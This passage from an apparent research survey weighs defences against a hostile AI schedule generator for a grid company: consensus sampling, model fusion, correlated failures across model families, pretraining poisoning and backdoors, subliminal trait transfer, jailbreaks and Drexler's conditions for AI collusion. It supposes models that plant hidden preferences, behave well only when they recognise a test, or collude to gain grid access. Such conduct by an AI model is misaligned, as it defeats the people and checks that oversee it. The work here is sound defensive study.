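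Even when the company controls a model, it can be difficult to compute the probability that the model produces a given output. Vyas and colleagues had this problem with diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same image, and adding up their probabilities is impractical. A language model that reasons at length before answering has the same problem, since many lines of reasoning could end in the same schedule.

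The probabilities that the models report also have to be genuine. The company can check that a model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, but Kalai and colleagues don't analyze the case where an adversary can misreport them.

For a company using a strong model, the algorithm's main drawback is that it discards good ideas that only that model would propose. Schedule C in the example could have been a brilliant plan that only the strong model could find, and the table would look the same. Kalai and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because the only generator to find a brilliant idea might also be the malicious one. They mention Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST adopted and that turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

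Checking the schedule's quality with a proof or a simulation wouldn't settle the matter, because a hidden harm could still be there.

### The precedent in copyright protection

Vyas and colleagues wanted to stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data so that each work appears in only one half, train a model on each half, and combine the two models, q₁ and q₂, into

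p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z,

where Z is now the overlap of the two models. Suppose each model has memorised one work and reproduces it half the time, but the two models otherwise behave identically. Neither would write the work that the other memorised, so the minimum for both works is zero and the combined model never produces them.

The formal condition is *near access-freeness*. A model meets it with a budget of k bits if no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under a safe model trained without the copyrighted work. The factor 2ᵏ plays the same role as R in consensus sampling, and the minimum of two models corresponds to s = 1.

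Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a standard image training set. They sampled from a model trained on the full set and rejected any output that was far more likely under that model than under either of two models trained on half the data each. The filter rejected 3.5% of the outputs, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either picture. In their language experiment, the combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals.

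This success carries over only partly to specification gaps. The image filter let an output be up to 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as under the safe model. That can be a useful limit for an exact copy, because Vyas and colleagues estimate that a model without access to a particular image would produce it with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. But many different schedules can cause harm through a specification gap. If one in 1,000 of the safe model's schedules depends on the remote supplier, the probability of such a schedule is about 2⁻¹⁰, so a budget of more than 10 bits gives no guarantee against it.

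With the copyright method, the developer also knows that every protected work is missing from at least one model's training data, because it split the data that way. The grid company has no such assurance about harms nobody has thought of, because nobody can split training data according to them.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proved that the guarantee has gaps even for copyright. In one construction, a user describes only the ideas in a work, which copyright doesn't protect, and the combined model returns the work word for word. This can happen when one model puts all its probability on the memorised work. The minimum is then zero for every other output, so dividing by Z raises the work's probability to 1, even if the minimum for the work was tiny. Consensus sampling with a fixed R would almost always abstain in this case, which is a strong argument for allowing abstention.

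Cohen also shows how to construct, for any budget k, however small, a model that meets the budget on every prompt but still lets a user recover the entire training set through enough prompts. A grid company that relies on agreement for every decision has the same problem, because small amounts of influence can add up across decisions. It would need a budget for the whole year as well as one for each decision.

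### Agreement one token at a time

Later copyright methods avoid the problem of long outputs by combining models at each token. Two models nearly always have some plausible next token in common, so the system never has to abstain. But their disagreement still adds up across tokens. At 0.228 bits per token, a 1,000-token output uses 228 bits of the budget, which weakens the guarantee by that amount.

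Combining models token by token can also drift towards one of the models and become vulnerable to reproducing what that model memorised, as Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024) found in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*. Their method, CP-Fuse, gives less weight at each token to whichever model has dominated the text so far. They tested it on models that they had deliberately overtrained on separate sets of 3,000 examples, and it cut copying by a factor of more than 25. Similarly, each step of a grid schedule can look acceptable to a safe model even when that model would almost never write the whole plan.

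*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a strong model with a much smaller one trained only on openly licensed text. At each token, the system stays as close to the strong model as it can without exceeding a fixed budget for diverging from the small one. It saves unused budget for later tokens and starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the strong model has memorised. Across six pairs of models, this closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the small one. Pairing a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1.8-billion-parameter one took about 1.1 times as long as running the large model alone. A byte-level version can combine models that split text into different tokens.

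He and colleagues suggest using the method wherever a trusted model should limit a more capable one, which is close to what the grid company wants. But their main guarantee limits the average divergence between the two models, which is weaker than a limit on every output. If the trusted model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a harmful schedule, a one-bit limit on every output keeps the combined system's risk at or below 2 in 1,000. A one-bit limit on the average allows a risk of about one in six, because the system can use all of the allowed divergence to make harmful schedules more likely. He and colleagues show that their method can also limit every output, and a company worried about a hostile strong model should choose that limit.

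### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful and proposes *reliable consensus sampling*, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R attempts. If all of them fail, it enters a "trace phase" and takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each of these, it adds up the probabilities from the k − s models that assign it the highest probability, then returns the output with the largest total.

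In the experiments, the safe members used probability distributions from three small Qwen models, and the hostile members used altered versions of those distributions. The table below gives averages over all settings, including those where the hostile models colluded and those where they made up half of the group. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Method | Answer from a safe model | Abstention | Answer from a hostile model |
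|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 12.6% | 75.8% | 11.7% |
| Reliable consensus sampling | 77.4% | 0% | 22.6% |

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* describes the rise from 12.6% to 77.4% as a fivefold improvement in safety. But that measure treats an abstention as no better than a hostile model's answer. Reliable consensus sampling gives far more answers from safe models, but also nearly twice as many from hostile ones. A hostile model's answer isn't necessarily harmful under consensus sampling, which accepts it only when other models might have written it. The trace phase has no such condition, so its additional answers from hostile models are more worrying.

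The method's risk bound has the same weakness. It is the original bound plus the chance of reaching the trace phase, (1 − Z)ᴿ, times the chance that this phase returns something harmful. The proof treats the added term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. But ordinary consensus sampling abstained about three quarters of the time in the experiments, which suggests that the trace phase would often decide the answer.

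With one attempt, reliable consensus sampling always returns its only draw, so like the plain mixture it returns schedule C a third of the time. With four attempts it still returns C at least 4% of the time, whereas consensus sampling never does. The final step favours C because the hostile model gives it a probability of 1, and neither safe model gives A or B a probability that high.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a given set of models, no rule can abstain less often than theirs without weakening the worst-case guarantee. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a compromise in which the system flips a coin after R failures to decide whether to abstain or enter the trace phase. Abstaining is usually better for the grid company, which can reuse last year's schedule. A system that has to answer immediately and has no safe fallback might reasonably accept the extra risk.

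## Whether different model families fail independently

Neither a mixed pool nor consensus sampling protects the grid company from a mistake that all its generators share. As a precaution, the company can buy models from different *model families*, which are groups that share a developer, a base model or a line of descent. How much this helps depends on *failure correlation*, the extent to which generators fail on the same inputs more often than they would by chance.

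### What independence means

Take a task at random from those the company cares about. Two generators fail independently if the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂.

If two generators fail independently and each fails on 10% of tasks, both fail on 1%, and a failure by one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. With three or more generators, independence requires that for every group of them, not just every pair, the chance that all fail equals the product of their individual failure rates.

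The correlation ρ measures the departure from this rule. It is 0 for independent generators and 1 for generators that always fail together. If both have the same failure probability p, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each fail on 10% of tasks (p = 10%) and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.44, both fail on about 5% of tasks, five times the rate if their failures were independent. When one fails, the other also fails about half the time.

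Correlation reduces how much a second generator helps when the first one has failed, although the average risk of a single random draw is still Σ wᵢhᵢ. Suppose two generators each submit one schedule, the company picks one at random, and the first schedule is harmful. The company picks a harmful schedule 55% of the time if the generators are independent, but 75% of the time if ρ is 0.44. Correlation also makes it more likely that every schedule in the pool is harmful, in which case no selection rule can help.

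Models from different developers may not fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared a Google model with one from the company Writer and knew of no public link between them. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Differently worded schedules may not be independent either, since they can still lead to the same supplier.

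### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They used records from two public leaderboards for multiple-choice questions.

On the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% for random choices.

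Kim and colleagues estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with higher agreement. On Helm, a shared developer added only about 2 percentage points, but when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, estimated agreement rose from 60% to about 74%. On HuggingFace, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. This is a problem for the grid company, because the models that write the best schedules may also be the most likely to share mistakes.

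Part of the effect of accuracy on agreement may be harmless. Accurate models miss mainly the hard questions, and some of those have one especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a few such questions in GPQA, a science test. Two OpenAI models in the same study also tended to avoid option D, whatever it contained, and habits like that can make models agree without any shared belief about science.

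*Chance-corrected agreement* tries to remove such effects. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The result depends on how chance is defined. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, using a chance baseline that preserved each model's tendency to pick particular letters. The pairs chose the same wrong option on 50% to 71% of the questions that both missed, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 shared errors, and the excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus.

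Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter test. They measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. They calculate the expected rate from the two models' error rates and how often other models' wrong answers coincide on each question. If two models are each wrong 30% of the time and fail independently, both will be wrong in 18% of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the two models should give the same wrong answer in 9% of those cases. An observed rate of 20% would then give κ ≈ 0.12.

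This correction is useful for comparing pairs of models, but it can hide the danger that worries the grid company. If every model prefers the remote supplier, the expected agreement is high and κ can be close to zero. The pool would then be full of the same mistake, but κ would not reveal anything unusual about any pair.

### The effective number of generators

The *effective number of generators* is how many fully independent generators would carry the same information as the correlated ones in use. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Suppose k generators have equally variable errors, with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

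σ² × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k.

For n independent generators, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine generators at ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9/4.52, or about two, independent generators. Adding more with the same correlation hardly helps. A hundred would be equivalent to 2.24, and the limit for any number is 1/ρ, or 2.27.

The example uses figures from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as judges. The correlation of 0.44 comes from RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. In the main experiment, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with their most common label. The average correlation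 was 0.39, which gives an effective number of 2.18.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Differences in how hard the sentence pairs are for people explain little of the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli tested this by grouping the pairs by how much the human labellers disagreed, then shuffling each model's errors within each group. This preserved any effect of difficulty for people but broke the other links between models, and the correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Some pairs may still be hard specifically for language models, but that is the kind of shared weakness that dilution needs to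 avoid.

### Does a different family help?

Kohli found only a small benefit from mixing model families. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, probably because the best judges fail on the same hard items.

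In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit in a practical task at Amazon. They gave seven models, each from a different family, three different prompts each, which made 21 judges. Each judge checked whether the descriptions of 12,726 products supported a stated fact, such as a colour or material. Errors correlated at 0.53 between prompts for the same model and at 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

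Given these correlations, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent judges when they are one model with three prompts, and to 1.8 when they are three model families with one prompt each. Accuracy was also higher with three families, at 91.8% compared with 89.9%. So the grid company would gain more from adding a model from a new family than from rewording its request to the same model.

The true correlations in *SynthAVE* may be higher. For 89% of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted the original label because most judges agreed with it, so a mistake shared by most judges could count as correct. An expert checked 400 of these labels and rejected 12, none of them among the 100 on which all the judges agreed. Unanimity was much more reliable than in Kohli's experiment, perhaps because a product description usually makes the correct label clear.

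Two further studies compare correlations within and across families. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families on a mix of mathematics and general questions, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers 17 models that answer questions about images. The table's last column shows 1/ρ for different families, which is the highest effective number the company could reach by adding one model from each of many equally correlated families.

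| Study | Same family | Different families | Highest possible effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 2.2 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, product facts | 0.53 (same model, new prompt) | 0.34 | 2.9 |
| *Hidden Clones*, images | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

Numerical estimates show similar or stronger dependence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of 15 small models estimating unknown quantities had an average correlation of 0.83, or 0.60 to 0.69 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives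 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

At least one study found an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' answers deviated from the desired ones on 62 tasks. Eight models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. The same pair had a correlation of 0.74 in the forecasting study, and in Kohli's study they were the most correlated of all 36 pairs, at 0.60. The three numbers aren't strictly comparable because the versions and measures differ. Still, the company probably can't look up whether two developers' models are independent. It would have to measure this on schedules, with the models it uses.

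### When every model fails

Even accurate correlations for every pair don't reveal how often the whole pool fails together. Suppose models A and B each fail half the time, independently. Model C also fails half the time, and there are two possible patterns:

- If C fails only when exactly one of A and B fails, all three never fail together.
- If C fails only when A and B both fail or both succeed, all three fail together a quarter of the time.

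Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases. If all three models were fully independent, they would fail together an eighth of the time. Chen proves that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them fail.

Chen also measured the difference with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models failed on the same 5.2% of the questions in MATH-500, while standard statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Faulty answer keys could account for some of them, since a wrong key makes every competent model fail.

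The question format also affects how often all the models fail together. When Chen asked GPQA questions without listing the options, all the models failed on 12.7% of them. Multiple choice can hide shared ignorance, because if enough models guess among four options, one will probably be right. A maintenance schedule has no list of options, so the free-response figure is more relevant. All the models also failed on 7.9% of Chen's coding tasks.

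### Predicting which models will fail together

The company wants to choose independent models before it knows which schedules are bad. Tieman and Markou tested whether models' ordinary writing helps identify which ones are independent. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, then used two measures of how much the models in each of the 703 pairs differed.

One measure compared the meaning of the answers. The other used a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two answers compress much better together than separately, they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou also scrambled the characters in every answer and repeated the measurement to remove the part of the distance that came only from how often each character appeared.

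On ten separate benchmarks, model pairs that were further apart by the compression measure shared fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The direction was the same on all ten. Average κ fell from 0.167 in the closest group of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant group.

After adjusting only for accuracy, difference in meaning had a correlation of −0.02 with shared errors, indistinguishable from zero. Average κ was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for the most distant. So a company that chose models because their schedules seemed to propose different things might gain no independence.

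The compression measure is a weak guide, though. A correlation of −0.22 leaves most of the variation between pairs unexplained, and even the most distant pairs shared more errors than expected by chance. The measure also has to be adjusted for character frequencies, because without the adjustment, more distant pairs tended to share slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether a pool chosen by this measure performs better. The company could use it to draw up a shortlist but would still have to test the models on its own tasks.

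### Similar ideas in open-ended answers

A schedule is more like an essay than a quiz answer, since many different versions could be acceptable. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied requests of this kind. It tested more than 70 models and reports detailed results for 25, each of which answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. A separate model converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and these were compared to give a similarity score for each pair of answers.

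Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Some phrases were identical. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang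 and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem of choosing a similarity threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from three developers for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The other metaphors formed a long tail, including a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Much of that tail came from five models that often offered several metaphors in one answer. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

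If suppliers followed the same pattern, a random draw from 15 models' schedules would pick the favourite about 80% of the time. The company could ask for less obvious choices. In the experiment, instructions such as telling the model to avoid what most models would write cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The shares are averages over 12 topics and count only answers with an identifiable idea.

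Neither study shows that models are less varied than people, because neither has a reliable set of human answers to compare them with. The river is an ancient metaphor, and people might choose it just as often. Similar answers also aren't necessarily a failure, since good generators should agree on a supplier if it is the best one. Agreement becomes dangerous when the popular choice has a flaw that the specification doesn't cover.

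### Rare harms and deliberate ones

In the quiz and judging studies, errors often affect 10% to 40% of answers. Harmful schedules may be much rarer, which would make correlation matter more. If two generators each write a harmful schedule once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both will do so on the same task about once in a million tasks. With ρ = 0.44, this happens about once in 2,300 tasks, or 440 times as often.

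Nobody knows whether a correlation measured on common errors also holds for rare ones. Even at the higher rate, the company would need about 23,000 tasks to see ten shared failures. Someone would also have to recognise the harmful schedules, including those whose harm the specification doesn't cover.

Deliberate harm is even harder to predict from these studies, because a hostile model chooses when to fail. Suppose an attacker has planted a hidden preference for the remote supplier in one model. A second model could make many of the same quiz errors without having that preference, and its schedules would still dilute the attack. And two models with unrelated quiz errors could both favour the supplier if the attacker had tampered with both. The company therefore can't tell whether two models have the same aims by checking whether their benchmark failures are correlated.

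Independence is also harder to measure in long outputs, because a schedule combines thousands of choices while a quiz answer is only one. Two models could disagree about the date of nearly every repair and still agree on the one purchase that creates the dependence, so an average over all the choices would make them look independent.

In a more relevant test, the company would ask each generator to plan a past year whose problems the engineers already understand, without showing it what happened, and count how often the generators make the same damaging decisions. This would reveal shared mistakes of kinds that people already recognise. A hostile model could still pass by behaving well whenever it recognised an old year.

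## Shared training data, copied models and coordination between generators

Benchmark results can't show whether two models have the same aims, so the grid company also has to ask how their developers made them. Models with different names and owners may have learned from the same web text, started as copies of the same model, trained on each other's answers, or been rewarded by the same grader. Any of these could give several generators the same preference for the remote supplier, and adding more of them to the pool would then do little to dilute that preference.

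### Web text that every developer collects

Developers *pretrain* language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, so rival companies collect many of the same pages. If trade websites praise the remote supplier and rarely mention the risk of depending on it, every model may learn to recommend it. Different model families share some mistakes, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because models can also get the same questions wrong just because those questions are hard.

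Someone could also plant such text on purpose. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders could feasibly get harmful text into web-crawled training data through websites' public discussion sections.

Attackers may not need to poison much of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They tried to give each one a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the behaviour was writing gibberish. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents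 made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same few hundred pages could therefore affect both the strong model and the weak one. But a lasting preference for one supplier may be harder to plant than a backdoor that produces gibberish, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor can survive such training. The backdoor was stronger in larger models and much weaker when the poisoned data was rarer.

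When developers collect and filter text in similar ways, a poisoned page is more likely to reach either all of their models or none of them. Suppose each of five developers has a 50% chance of including the page. If they decide independently, all five models learn from it about 3% of the time. If they use the same crawl and the same filter, all five learn from it 50% of the time. The page reaches 2.5 models on average in both cases, so the risk from choosing a generator at random is the same. But a rule based on agreement between models needs some unaffected models, and with a shared crawl and filter there are none half the time.

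### Copied models

A company can avoid the cost of pretraining by adapting someone else's open model. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Two companies' products may therefore be adapted from the same model, and any flaw that survives the adaptation will be in both. The grid company should ask which base model a product uses as well as who sells it.

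Models can also become related through *distillation*, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). If the teacher's answers recommend the remote supplier, the student can learn to recommend it too, whatever base model it started from. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The weak model that the grid company trusts may therefore have learned from the model whose influence it is supposed to limit.

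Developers also accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar complaints that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had named more companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. US security agencies alleged that six Chinese developers had extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

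The accusers compete with the companies they accuse and have published little of their evidence. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence for earlier claims about Kimi K3. In the United States, Elon Musk has acknowledged some distillation. When a lawyer asked him in a California court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to train Grok, he answered "Partly" and called it a general practice among AI companies.

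The relationships can also change with each release. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%. According to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*, the latest DeepSeek and Moonshot models relied heavily on OpenAI's model instead. If that's right, a test last year that found two developers' models fairly independent may be weak evidence about the current versions.

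Similar feedback could have a similar effect. After pretraining, developers reward a model for answers that a grader prefers, and the grader is often another model. If two developers use a grader that overlooks dependence on a supplier, both of their models can learn to overlook it. There is little evidence for this. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which made Claude a source of rewards for training, but Anthropic described only the requests to Claude and not what DeepSeek's models learned.

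### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can pick up preferences that the teacher's outputs don't state. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller Qwen model.

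Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Acquiring a trait shifts the teacher's weights in some direction. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on any subject, training tends to push its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires some of the trait too. Training doesn't push a student with unrelated weights towards the teacher in this way, and Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models with different base models.

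Later studies differ on whether using a different base model prevents the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

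*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared many pairs of small models that differed in specific ways. For each pair, it measured how likely the student was to name the teacher's favourite animal and compared this with the likelihood for control students, whose teachers had no such preference. The table's second column shows how many students exceeded every control, and the last column shows the typical increase among those students.

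| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
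| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A common origin therefore makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. The signal can also be simple. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students that shared their teacher's model still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as before. For OLMo models, the figure was 5% to 36%.

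Transfer between different models was more consistent when students were trained on the teacher's probability for every possible next token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models and from open ones, but usually not from a rival's commercial service. Ordinary text may also transfer more than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two other teams that passed preferences between model families through text after removing any mention of the preference.

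More useful traits than the harmless tastes in these examples can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained students on a Qwen model's answers to general instructions. The Qwen model counted letters with 97.6% accuracy. In the best version of the experiment, a student with the same base improved from about 27% to 59.8% at counting letters, while a student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, almost the same as its control's 9.3%. The paper also reports that backdoors can pass between models with the same base.

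The grid company's weak model could therefore pick up a preference for the supplier from training data that never mentions suppliers, so nobody would find the preference by reading the data. Choosing a weak model with a different base from the strong model's reduces this risk. Choosing one that was never trained on the strong model's outputs would reduce it further, but the company can only do this if the developer discloses how the weak model was trained.

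### Why dilution works against a backdoor but not a jailbreak

Suppose source-first selection gives five models equal weight, and an attacker has planted a backdoor in one of them. Even if the trigger always makes the backdoored model propose the remote supplier, the company selects that model's schedule only 20% of the time. Adding a sixth model would lower this to 17%.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to ignore its rules, and some jailbreaks work on many models. Suppose the supplier's catalogue contains one, and every model must read the catalogue to write a schedule. As with accidental harm, the attack's overall chance of success is the weighted average of its success rates on the individual generators.

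The backdoor works 100% of the time on one model and never on the rest, so each model added lowers the average success rate. If the jailbreak works 80% of the time on every model, the average stays at 80% however many models are added.

Consensus sampling has the same limitation. It rejects the backdoored model's schedule because the other models would almost never write it. But when the jailbreak works, all five would write much the same harmful schedule, so the algorithm accepts it. The guarantee still holds, but it depends on the risk from the safest models on that particular prompt, and there may be no safe models for it.

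To dilute a jailbreak, the company needs generators that respond differently to the same input. Text designed to manipulate language models probably won't work on the engineers, and it can't affect a simple scheduling program that reads only prices and dates. A backdoor would also be hard to dilute if poisoned web pages had planted it in all five models, because its trigger would have the same effect as a jailbreak that works on all of them.

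### How much separate training data would help

A developer could prevent a shared backdoor by training the generators on separate data, as researchers have done to stop models from copying protected works, but it matters how the developer divides the data. If it splits documents at random between two models and 250 of them are poisoned, each model trains on about 125 poisoned documents. That may or may not be enough to create a backdoor, since 100 failed and 250 worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But an attacker could overcome the split by planting twice as many. If the developer instead assigns each website to only one model, poison on any one site reaches only that model.

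Even then, separate documents describe the same world. If every trade journal praises the supplier, two models trained on different journals will both learn a favorable view of it. Many web pages now also contain text by the same few AI models, so both halves of the data could include the same model's writing. The separation also has to continue after pretraining, because if both students later train on the strong model's answers, they can acquire its preferences anyway.

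Dividing the training data between models leaves less for each one. A common rule of thumb, which Souly and colleagues followed, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, 260 billion tokens are enough for one model with 13 billion parameters, or four models with 3.25 billion each. Since the computing power needed for training grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens, each small model would get a sixteenth as much as the large one. Developers often train small models on more tokens than the rule suggests, so the disadvantage may be smaller in practice. But some knowledge appears in only a few places. If only one model was trained on the manual for an old type of electrical transformer, the others can't properly plan that transformer's maintenance.

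Separate training data is more realistic for a small specialised model than for a leading one. A grid company can't ask several leading developers to divide the web among themselves, but it might be able to commission a small model trained on engineering texts of known origin. That model would at least be independent of what the other models learned from anonymous web pages.

### Drexler's case against inevitable collusion

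Capable generators might also cooperate on purpose, whereas the problems described so far can arise without any model intending them. For example, several models could propose control software that gives AI systems more access to the grid, because each expects to benefit. If all the models in the pool did this, their different developers and training would offer no protection.

Eric Drexler, whose open agency model relies on many competing systems, thinks designers can prevent them from colluding. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates an argument from an earlier technical report, which lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

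| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works if only some take part | A plan that fails unless all take part |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Free communication | Few, restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Single decisions and little visibility |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of it |

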